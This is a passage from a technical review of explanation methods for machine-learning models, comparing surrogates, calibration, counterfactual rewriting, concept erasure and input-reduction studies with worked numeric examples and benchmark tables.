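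Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It didn't fall on FEVER, a fact-checking task, and fell by 1.46 points on Evidence Inference, which uses reports of medical trials. Hase and colleagues consider this a small loss in exchange for explanations that depend on what the model has learned, as readers expect, rather than on its random starting weights. A company that competes on accuracy might disagree, and people who can't retrain the model can't use the method.

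### A second model for incomplete inputs

If the original model $f$ must stay unchanged, researchers can train a surrogate model $g$ to replace it when parts of the input are missing. The surrogate receives an input with random features hidden and learns to match the output of $f$ for the complete input. Covert, Kim and Lee fine-tuned a copy of the original transformer as their surrogate. For each image, they drew a random number of patches to show, from 0 to all 196, and then chose that many patches at random.

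The surrogate's input must show which features are hidden. *FastSHAP* (2021) marks them with a value that never occurs in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) instead sets them to zero and adds a second list of inputs that records which features are hidden, so that the surrogate can distinguish a real zero from a missing value. This list serves the same purpose as the box on the hospital form in the earlier example of the missing blood-sugar reading.

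A well-trained surrogate computes something familiar. Recall the snowy photographs, where the classifier returned 0.9 for pointed ears and 0.3 for floppy ones, and 90% of the animals had pointed ears. With the ears hidden, all these photographs look the same to the surrogate, so it has to give one answer for all of them. If $g$ is that answer, its average squared error is

$$0.9\,(0.9-g)^2 + 0.1\,(0.3-g)^2,$$

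which is smallest at $g = 0.84$, the average of the classifier's outputs. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues prove the general result. The best surrogate returns the output under conditional replacement, and this also holds for the loss usually used with probabilities. A surrogate therefore reaches the goal of the second view without painting or writing anything, and a single run replaces the average over many fillings. It also saves the explainer from having to judge whether the fillings look realistic.

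It also inherits that view's main weakness. In Janzing and his co-authors' example of a model that ignores its second input, that input would still get half of the credit with an ideal surrogate, because it reveals the first input. *FastSHAP* acknowledges this and describes its scores as reflecting the information a feature carries rather than its role in the model's formula. A real surrogate is never ideal, because it has to learn the answers for an enormous number of possible gaps from a limited number of examples, and its errors directly affect the explanation.

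### Correcting the output

Retraining a large model is expensive, and customers of a commercial service can't do it at all. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose to leave the network frozen and correct what comes out of it. Their method, MCal, works on the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for a blanked input, MCal replaces it with

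$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a square table of weights and $b$ a list of constants, one per class. To fit them, the researchers blank out parts of many inputs and adjust $W$ and $b$ until the corrected outputs match, as closely as possible, the labels that the model gave to the complete inputs. The fit has no false optimum to get stuck in and took at most five seconds in their tests. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to find.

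Suppose a network labels a complete brain scan "tumour", but when some patches are blacked out, its logits are 1.0 for "tumour" and 2.0 for "healthy", so the probability of "tumour" is 0.27. If black patches generally raise the "healthy" logit by about 1.5, MCal can learn to subtract that amount. The corrected logits are 1.0 and 0.5, and the probability of "tumour" rises to 0.62. These numbers are invented, but Sridhar and colleagues observed this kind of shift towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible.

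They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without blanks. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of blanked inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a model classifies 50% of complete scans as healthy but 80% of blanked ones, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

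The researchers tested a vision transformer on three sets of medical images, the language model Llama 3.1 on two sets of exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on three tables of patient data. The figures are averages over many removal rates, up to 15/16 for images and 9/10 for text and tables.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other filling | Retraining | Built-in masking | MCal |
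|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (scans) | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.1700 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.1520 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient data) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
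| Breast Cancer (patient data) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (patient data) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining has the lowest on the brain scans. This comparison favours MCal somewhat, because the table compares a set of corrections, each fitted to one rate of removal, with a single retrained model. Sridhar and colleagues say that a single correction for all rates usually does worse than retraining. Retraining also barely helped on the exam questions, although Hase and colleagues got large gains from it with BERT, so a different training run might have done better.

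### When built-in masking fails

The column for built-in masking gives little support to the idea that token dropping is the solution. For images, built-in masking means blocking attention to the missing patches, following Jain and colleagues. This lowered the bias by 12% on the X-rays and 18% on the tissue images, but raised it by 19% on the brain scans. Changes of this size may be noise, since the columns for the uncorrected model and "other filling" differ by up to 41% on the three tables of patient data, even though the paper describes both as putting in the mean. The safest reading is that blocking attention made little difference for images.

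Blocking attention reduced Llama's bias by 83% on MedQA, but by much less on MedMCQA. For XGBoost, built-in masking means entering a special code for a missing value, which doubled or nearly tripled the bias on two of the three datasets. This is probably because each decision tree sends missing values down a default branch, and if the training data had few missing values, there was little basis for choosing that branch.

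These results contradict Jain and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues mainly compared a transformer with dropped tokens to a ResNet with black patches, while Sridhar and colleagues compared two ways of removing patches from a transformer. Sridhar and colleagues also removed up to 15 of every 16 patches, far more than the quarter that Covert, Kim and Lee found harmless. Unlike ImageNet photographs, medical images fall into few classes, and one of them, "healthy", is the natural answer when a scan shows nothing suspicious.

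The measure can give even an ideal model a high bias. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and all patches are missing. An ideal model would give "healthy" a probability of 0.6 every time, so it would always predict "healthy". Its measured bias would be ln(1/0.6), about 0.51, which is more than any figure in the table. The measure can also miss real errors. If missing patches change ten predictions from tumour to healthy and ten from healthy to tumour, the share of each label stays the same and the bias is zero.

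MCal's low scores also follow partly from how it is fitted. Fitting $b$ makes the average corrected probability of each class equal to that class's share among the labels for complete inputs, at least on the examples used for the fit. The measure counts labels instead of averaging probabilities, so a low score isn't guaranteed, but the correction aims at almost the same target. A test on the brain scans is more relevant to explanations. When LIME and SHAP ran on the corrected model, the features they ranked highest preserved more of the original confidence when everything else was blank. But MCal had been fitted to restore the original prediction from partial scans, so some improvement was to be expected whatever the ranking.

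An affine correction also can't recover information the network has already lost. If a scan with a tumour and one without produce the same logits once parts of them are blacked out, MCal produces the same output for both. Sridhar and colleagues call the bias superficial because such a simple correction removed it, but concede that this may not hold for every kind of model. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) show a related fault, that models give systematically unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanations use. They adjust the model's confidence, whereas MCal corrects the drift towards particular classes.

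### Is it still the same model?

One objection to all of these methods is that someone who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan or labelled a husky as a wolf gets an explanation of a different model. Jain and colleagues raise this objection against retraining, since findings about the retrained model might not hold for the original, and Balasubramanian and Feizi call a retrained network "only a surrogate".

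Retraining could give misleading explanations of the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on wolves in snow. If we retrain it on the same photographs with random patches missing, the snow will sometimes be hidden, so the new model may learn to use the shape of a wolf's muzzle. Its explanations may then highlight the muzzle, which would be correct for the new model, but the original model, still in use, would rely on the snow.

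Checking that the two models agree on ordinary photographs is not enough to rule this out, because models can agree on complete inputs while relying on different features. In the data of Janzing and his co-authors, the two inputs were always equal, so a model that uses only the first agrees on every example with a model that uses only the second. Similarly, if wolves and snow always occur together, testing on ordinary photographs can't show that retraining has changed what the model relies on.

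Dropping tokens and layer masking are the easiest methods to defend against the objection that they create a second model. Both keep every weight, and a complete image passes through the network exactly as before. They change only the rule for partial images, and every removal method has to add such a rule. The weights may still produce poor results under the new rule, as they did in the untrained transformers.

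If the company deploys the model produced by Counterfactual Training, which was trained on inputs with features removed, the explained model is the deployed one. The objection then no longer applies, but accuracy falls by about 0.7 points. If the company keeps the old model in service, the objection applies in full.

A surrogate is a different model from $f$, but unlike a retrained model, it learns from the outputs of $f$ rather than the true labels, so its training doesn't push it to become a better wolf detector. If $f$ relies on snow, the surrogate will predict "wolf" whenever the visible patches suggest snow. But if every wolf in the data stands in snow, a visible muzzle also suggests snow, so the explanation assigns importance to the muzzle even though $f$ relies on the snow. Hase and colleagues object more generally that explanations judged with a separate model may not be faithful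 to the model that does the task.

MCal lies in between. Sridhar and colleagues write that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they recommend using the corrected version in practice, which would settle the matter in the same way as Counterfactual Training. An explainer who keeps using the original classifier can at least publish $W$ and $b$ so that anyone can see what the correction did. But if each rate of removal has its own correction, the change from one correction to the next can by itself make a patch seem important. Suppose the correction for eight missing patches subtracts 1.5 from the "healthy" logit and the one for nine subtracts 1.7. In the brain-scan example, removing a ninth patch that the network ignores would then raise the probability of "tumour" from 0.62 to 0.67, and the patch would get a score that came entirely from the correction.

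## Fourth view: compare two versions of a text

A text always has some tone, formality and length, whereas the first three views all assume that a feature could, at least in principle, be missing. On the fourth view, explainers should therefore ask what changes when such a property goes from one stated value to another, such as from formal to casual or from 50 words to 200, rather than what the model would do without it. The explainer produces a second version of the text that differs only in that property and compares the model's outputs for the two versions.

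As in the first view, the result depends on a stated alternative. Here the alternative is an ordinary text, so it is more likely to resemble the model's training data, but it is hard to write a second version that differs in only one respect.

### The average effect of a change

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use these scores to train the language model to give responses that people prefer. If the reward model gives extra points for length, the language model will learn to write needlessly long responses.

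Comparing the average scores of long and short responses may not isolate the effect of length, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, if the negative responses in a dataset happen to contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negativity, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores.

What the researchers want is the average effect of changing the property alone. Let $R(X, Y)$ be the score of response $Y$ to prompt $X$, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of the same response, one with the property and one without, that are otherwise identical. The average effect is

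$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\bigr].$$

The average can cover all responses, only those that already have the property, or only those that lack it. These averages can differ. For example, a reward model's score may fall a lot when a helpful response is made unhelpful, but rise only a little when an unhelpful one is made helpful.

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so Reber and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o to write the other. They instruct it to make the response more positive, for example, and to change nothing else.

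### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o changes other things anyway. For instance, it nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction, so the difference in score between an original and its rewrite includes the effect of those corrections.

The solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the property's original value, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original text. Both have been through GPT-4o, so both lack typos.

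To test this, the researchers added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so the true effect should be about zero. The table shows one of these reviews.

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of…" | no | no | −5.6 |
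| Rewrite of the rewrite: "It was great to see some of…" | yes | no | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, the measured effect of beginning with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but this difference comes from the typos. With two rewrites, the measured effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. Suppose that the score is a sum $g(w) + h(s)$, where $w$ is the value of the property and $s$ stands for the side features that a rewrite may alter, such as spelling. For an original with the property, comparing it with one rewrite gives

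$$g(1) - g(0) + \bigl[h(s) - h(s')\bigr],$$

where $s'$ describes the side features after the rewrite. The bracket is the error. Comparing the two rewritten texts gives

$$g(1) - g(0) + \bigl[h(s'') - h(s')\bigr],$$

where $s''$ describes the side features after the second rewrite. If $s'$ and $s''$ come from the same distribution, the bracket is zero on average.

The first assumption is that side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when it makes a text positive as when it makes it negative. One of the paper's samples seems to violate this. The original response lists what a degree in criminal justice can do, and GPT-4o made it negative by writing that the degree is "unable to" do these things, which presumably also made it false. The response's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made it positive again.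 The second rewrite can't cancel an error that only the negative version contains, so the method attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment.

The second assumption is that the score is a sum, so that the property and the side features don't affect each other's contribution. Suppose a reward model gives points for politeness only if a text has no typos. If every text in a dataset has typos, politeness has no effect on the actual scores. RATE would still find an effect, because it compares two corrected texts. Reber and colleagues say their proof shows that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in some situations. They don't claim that the assumptions always hold.

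### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel experiment, the researchers varied how many words in the vowel-initial reviews had typos. As typos increased, the effect appeared more negative in the simple comparison of averages and with one rewrite, but stayed near zero with two rewrites.

A single rewrite fails here because only one group has typos. Correcting typos lowers the apparent effect in reviews that begin with a vowel and raises it in the others. If both groups had the same number of typos, these errors would be equal in size and would cancel. A single rewrite can therefore be adequate for estimating the overall average effect when the side features are unrelated to the property, but not for estimating the effect in either group separately.

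A second test measured how much length affects a sentiment classifier's output, an effect that should be small. The researchers selected about 9,000 film reviews so that length and sentiment became more closely related, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The results from comparing averages changed greatly. Using one rewrite gave results near zero that drifted downwards, while using two gave results that hardly changed. A third test measured how helpfulness affects a reward model's score. The true effect was unknown but should have stayed the same as helpful responses became more complex. Using two rewrites again gave the steadiest results.

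These tests are good evidence that the second rewrite removes errors caused by side features that GPT-4o changes the same way in both directions. They don't cover the harder case of the criminal justice degree, where the side change depends on the direction. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

### How much do reward models favour length?

Researchers often report that reward models prefer long responses. Reber and colleagues applied their method to several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than the simple comparison of averages showed. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of the models had been designed to correct length bias in another. By their measure, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the model may also have begun to penalise complexity.

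Their conclusion depends on what "longer" means. Long responses in ordinary data often contain more information, and a reward model might reasonably score them higher for that. A rewriter told to lengthen a response and change nothing else is supposed to add words without adding content. Such padding could have little effect on the score even if the model strongly favors long responses as people normally write them.

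The second rewrite may also fail to restore the original length. One short response listed the advantages of solid-state drives, and its first item had four words. GPT-4o tidied the list and expanded it. When told to make it shorter again, it wrote a first item of about 14 words. The three versions scored 0.134, 0.174 and 0.163. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.040, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.010. Part of that reduction is the intended correction for better formatting, but part may arise because the last version was still fairly long, as GPT-4o was only told to shorten the text it received. If this is common, the method compares long responses with medium ones and underestimates the effect of length.

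### Erasing a property inside the model

A different approach leaves the text alone and alters the model's internal representation of it. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) chose this approach in *CausaLM* because they thought that generating a text that differed from another in only one concept was intractable in most cases. They also saw that deleting words wouldn't be enough. If someone deletes a politician's name from an article, a classifier can probably still tell from the rest who the article is about.

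They give BERT an extra round of training that makes it "forget" one concept, such as the use of adjectives, and keep another that is related to it, such as which politician the text discusses. The training minimises

$$L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}.$$

The first term is BERT's error on its usual language tasks, and the second is its error in predicting the concept to be kept. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the error of a small detector that tries to predict the unwanted concept from BERT's representation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this error. The detector is trained to reduce the error, while BERT is trained to increase it. If BERT's training succeeds, the detector can no longer find the concept.

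The researchers then train one sentiment classifier on the altered BERT and one on the ordinary BERT, and add up the absolute differences between their outputs. If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. This sum measures the size of the change but not its direction. It also compares two separately trained models, so the objection to retraining under the third view applies here too.

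*LEACE* (2023) replaces the contest between BERT and a detector with a formula, and needs no retraining. It also defines exactly what "erased" means: no linear classifier, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, predicts the concept better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this is the case exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. The formula achieves this while changing the representations as little as possible:

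$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W \bigl(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\bigr).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions related to the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, such as formal and informal, $P$ picks out only the direction between the two averages.

Suppose there are equal numbers of formal and informal texts, and that the formal ones average 3 along this direction and the informal ones 1. After erasure, every text has the value 2. A method meant to remove formality therefore gives every text the average amount of it, at least in the part that a linear classifier can detect. This is the same operation as filling a gap in a photograph with the mean colour, but inside the network.

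Information about formality can survive this erasure. Suppose a number in the representation is −1, −1 and 2 for three formal texts and 0 for every informal one. Both averages are 0, so the concept counts as erased. But squaring the number separates the two groups perfectly, and later layers of a neural network can compute such functions. Even without squaring, the informal text has the higher number in two out of three pairs of one formal and one informal text. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about rankings and notes that some linear scores can still be informative when the averages are equal. *LEACE* proposes repeating the erasure at every layer, which leaves later layers less information about the concept but doesn't guarantee that non-linear traces are removed.

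Erasing a concept also measures a different effect from changing its value. Feder and his co-authors contrast the effect of a concept's existence with the effect of changing a person's hair from blond to black. Measuring the effect of existence makes sense for a symptom in a medical report, but for formality it again raises the problem of a text with no tone.

### Restaurant reviews that people edited

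Comparing these methods requires texts for which researchers know the correct effect of a change. CEBaB, a benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, provides restaurant reviews together with versions that people edited to change one aspect: the food, service, ambiance or noise. The difference between a model's outputs for the two versions serves as the correct effect.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used CEBaB to compare rewriting with matching. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a language model can rewrite the review to make the waiter friendly. Matching instead searches a collection of existing reviews for one with good service that is otherwise similar, perhaps one that praises the atmosphere, the pizza and the service. At explanation time, matching needs only a small language model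 to compare reviews, not a large one to write new text, so it can be up to 1,000 times faster. But the match will differ from the original in many details.

Rewriting did much better than matching. Its error, averaged over 24 kinds of change and five sentiment models, was 0.30 when the language model was given three examples of good edits. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, and choosing a review at random gave 0.66. Matching did worse mostly because the collection had too few good candidates. When the researchers added the human edits to the collection, the error for matching fell to 0.09.

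Gat and colleagues also introduced a requirement called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger effect on the model. An explanation can meet this requirement even if it gets the sizes of the effects wrong, which is useful for methods whose scores have no natural unit. They prove that explanations from approximate rewrites meet the requirement, but the proof assumes that the model's output for such a rewrite is right on average. Whether a given rewriter satisfies this assumption has to be tested experimentally.

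### Texts from an artificial world

A person's edit may not show what the text would have been if the facts had been different. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore built three datasets in which they control how each text is produced. The datasets contain interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, posts about symptoms for predicting a disease, and personal statements for judging job applicants.

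In the first dataset, equations determine each nurse's characteristics. The department, for example, is

$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon),$$

where $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $R$ is a code from 0 to 3 for race, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Department 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. For a man with $R = 0$ and a noise value of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, so he works in psychiatry. GPT-4o then writes the interview from the list of characteristics, a template that fixes the structure, and a persona with a few personal facts.

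To see what the interview would have been if the nurse were a woman, the researchers change $G$ to 0 and keep the noise, template and persona the same. The sum becomes 1.2, which moves her to intensive care. GPT-4o then writes a new interview with both changes, using a setting that always gives the same text for the same instructions. This new interview is called a structural counterfactual.

This effect and the one RATE measures are both legitimate, but they are different quantities. RATE tries to hold everything except the property fixed, so its effect is the model's response to gender itself. The second interview includes everything that follows from the nurse's gender in this artificial world, so the effect here is the model's response to a person who would have had a different career.

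Toker and her co-authors explained five models: three that they had trained on the task, plus Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without such training. They tested eight methods. The table leaves out ConceptShap because it only describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Order-faithfulness here is the share of comparisons that a method puts in the right order, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Order-faithfulness | Error |
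|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Matching with a model trained on the same task | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of each concept | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Matching on predicted values of each concept | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Matching with a model of sentence similarity | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general language model | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.46 | 0.65 |

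Rewriting, the best method on CEBaB, ordered the changes no better than guessing. LEACE did slightly worse, but the researchers ran it only on the disease posts, where erasing a symptom clearly means that the patient doesn't have it. They consider erasure ill-defined for gender or occupation, which can't be absent in this way. On the disease posts alone, rewriting scored 0.36, LEACE 0.46, and the best matching method 0.75. This comparison is still approximate, because they ran LEACE on only the three trained models.

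Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by how each benchmark got its reference texts. People wrote CEBaB's by editing short reviews, and a language model scores well because it edits such reviews in much the same way. LIBERTy's reference texts follow the equations, which the language model has no access to. Matching does better there because its candidates come from the same artificial data, in which gender and department are already related as the equations specify.

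The explanation is plausible, and one of the paper's side experiments supports part of it. The researchers tried four prompts for having Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the job applications. The prompt used in the main experiment held the causes of the changed property fixed and let its consequences vary, and it scored 0.54. A prompt that held all the other properties fixed scored 0.58, even though the consequences do vary in the reference texts. So Gemini's guesses about the consequences seem to have done more harm than good. The researchers describe the first prompt as the best, but their table shows otherwise. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models probably edit more precisely, but even a more skilled model couldn't work out that being a man adds 0.5 to the department code.

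Side changes such as corrected typos are a less likely cause of the low order-faithfulness, because the measure compares two changes to the same text. Subtracting one estimated effect from the other cancels the output for the original text and any error that both rewrites share. Rewriting twice, which LIBERTy didn't test, might therefore make the errors smaller without improving the ranking much.

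The result matters most to someone who wants to know how a model would have treated a different person. It matters less for testing whether the model reacts to a formal tone, because the reference texts in LIBERTy change more than one thing by design.

The datasets also make it possible to measure the models directly. Changing an applicant's race, gender or age affected GPT-4o's judgements less than those of the trained models, and the researchers think this is probably due to its safety training. But in the workplace violence data, race affected GPT-4o's judgements more than those of any of the other four models.

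### What the instruction leaves open

The explainer has to describe the property to the rewriter, and the wording determines what the experiment measures. Reber and colleagues note that an instruction to make a response "more helpful" gives different rewrites from one that also asks for additional relevant information. Neither instruction is the correct version of helpfulness. They recommend trying instructions, reading the results and adjusting the wording, which is sensible but leaves part of the definition to the researcher's judgement.

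Sometimes it's unclear what should stay the same. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of turning a text from American into British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if the change concerns the country the text is about and not just the spelling. They also doubt that even a fluent person could turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" as it was.

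Some texts don't have the property at all. For example, GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size. After two rewrites, the question mentioned clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by eye and avoid datasets that contain many of them.

There is no ground truth for checking that a rewrite changed nothing else. Readers can check whether the tone changed, but they can't list every other feature a model might respond to. In LIBERTy, annotators rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts of a pair in parallel worlds, and the average was 4.44 out of 5. The pairs therefore look right to people, but a model may still react to a difference that people overlook.

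In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) avoid part of the problem by treating the rewrite itself as the change under study. They study how readers react to posts, but the idea applies equally to a model's output. If $g$ is running a certain prompt on a text, the average effect of $g$ is well defined even if the prompt changes more than the intended feature. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people may question whether such a prompt changes only one aspect of the language. Two teams that study anger with different prompts would then measure different effects, and each would need further evidence to tell how much of its result was due to anger.

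## Do answers on unfamiliar inputs show how a model works?

Unlike a rewritten text, a photograph covered in grey squares or a question with half its words missing often isn't an ordinary input. The views disagree about how much we can learn about a model from its output on such inputs. On the first view, this output is evidence about the model like any other. Supporters of the second and third views think it can mislead, which is one reason they fill gaps with plausible content or train the model on inputs with gaps.

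### The two arguments

The argument for trusting such outputs has three premises.

1. An explanation of a trained model should describe the function that the model computes.
2. This function has an output for every complete input, whether or not the training data contained anything like it.
3. If two inputs differ only in the replaced feature, nothing but the replacement can have caused the difference between their outputs.

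The difference is therefore a fact about how the model works. Hase and colleagues accept the third premise, although they oppose explanations built on unfamiliar inputs. An older objection held that nobody can tell whether an output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, since replacing the features changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if blanked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

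Their own argument concerns what readers take an explanation to mean.

1. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model has learned from data about which features count as evidence.
2. Training data put few constraints on outputs for inputs unlike any in the data. Those outputs therefore depend heavily on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that its design gives it before training.
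3. Explanations by removal are calculated from such outputs.

So the explanation gives readers a different kind of information than they expect. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model trained to rate single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain a rating, someone replaces the word with a mask token and compares the model's outputs for the two. The dictionary doesn't contain a lone mask token. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and the mask token 0.50. The score for "superb" is the difference, 0.45. A copy trained with another seed might also give "superb" 0.95 but give the mask token 0.90, which would reduce the score to 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) The change in the mask token's output wouldn't affect how the words rank, because the same amount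 is subtracted from every word's probability. In longer texts it might, because each set of removed words leaves a different unfamiliar input.

The two conclusions are compatible. A score of 0.05 can accurately describe the second copy and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the copy learned little about "superb". A supporter of the first view could answer that a better caption would fix this, such as "change in output when a mask token replaces this word". That caption would be accurate, but few people who ask why a model rejected them want to know how it responds to mask tokens.

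The second argument is weakest at its second premise. Hase and colleagues note that seeds also affect outputs on ordinary inputs, so the argument holds only if seeds affect outputs more on unfamiliar inputs, which is an empirical claim.

### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that seems least important to the model's answer for as long as the answer stays the same. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", although one would expect the important words to remain. The model still picked the correct answer from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

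Reduced texts were typically this short, averaging between 1.5 and 2.3 words in three tasks (answering questions about passages, answering questions about pictures, and judging whether one sentence follows from another). On the passage task, people scored 81 out of 100 with the full questions and 32 with the reduced ones. When they saw a reduced question beside one cut at random to the same length, they chose each about equally often.

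In one example, a passage gave the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. The model correctly answered where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the first word that the procedure deleted from the question was "Broncos". The model's confidence hardly changed, although the question no longer specified a team. Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the method, arguing that the deletion revealed how little weight the model gave the word. They may be right, but the model might use a team's name when there is one and fall back on a default answer when there isn't. Asking where the Panthers practised would separate these possibilities without using an unfamiliar input.

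Default answers seem to explain part of the result. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, two larger pretrained models. On the same passages, the most common reduced question was empty, accounting for 40% of cases. In those cases the model gave its original answer from the passage alone, so it would be wrong to look for a hidden meaning in the last word deleted. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the full one in 85% of cases, so pretraining had not solved the problem.

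Feng and colleagues then trained their models further to be unsure about the reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed (from 77.4 to 78.0 on the passages), but the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Two models can perform almost equally well on complete questions and respond very differently to fragments, which supports the second premise of Hase and colleagues.

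Their own experiments also support this. They searched at random for small sets of tokens that would preserve BERT's confidence about pairs of sentences. On average, an ordinary model was 1.5 percentage points more confident with the best sets than with the full text. A model given Counterfactual Training, which included texts with most of their tokens missing, was 15.4 points less confident with the best sets than with the full text.

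Longpre and colleagues suggest instead that fragments which mean nothing to people may contain signals that are useful to a model. They found that the reduced questions of models trained with different seeds overlapped by 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for questions shortened at random. If the seed determined most of what a model does with fragments, the overlap should have been much lower. Training BERT to make less confident predictions on fragments also lowered its scores on twelve other datasets by an average of 2.7 points, though the effect varied a lot between datasets.

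### Photographs with 95% of their pixels missing

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did something similar with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until 5% remained. The result looks like a few coloured dots on a plain background. The table gives results for ResNet18, a convolutional network.

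| Who or what classifies | Pixels shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | all | 95.2% |
| Ordinary network | 5%, chosen for this network | 94.8% |
| Ordinary network | 5%, chosen at random | 10.1% |
| Copy trained with another seed | 5%, chosen for the first network | 25.8% |
| New network trained on 5% of the pixels | 5%, chosen for an ordinary network | 95.0% |
| New network trained on 5% of the pixels | 5%, chosen at random | 51.3% |
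| Four people | 5%, chosen for one of three networks | 19.2% |

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing relevant. They also found it on ImageNet's larger photographs. For a picture of a pizza, the pixels that were enough for the classification lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table behind it.

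In the third row, where a random 5% of the pixels were kept, the network did no better than guessing, so the result in the second row doesn't come from a general ability to recognise blanked photographs. There are more than $10^{80}$ ways to keep 5% of the pixels in one of these pictures, and the procedure searched for one that preserved the answer. Its success proves that such a set exists, but not that the network relies on those pixels when given the whole photograph.

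The fourth row is the best evidence in this literature that the seed matters. The copy had the same design and the same kind of training as the first network. Such copies classify complete photographs almost equally well, but this one recognised only about a quarter of the blanked photographs. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the procedure had tailored the pixels to the first network. A fairer comparison would blank the photographs without using either network and measure how much the two networks' outputs differ.

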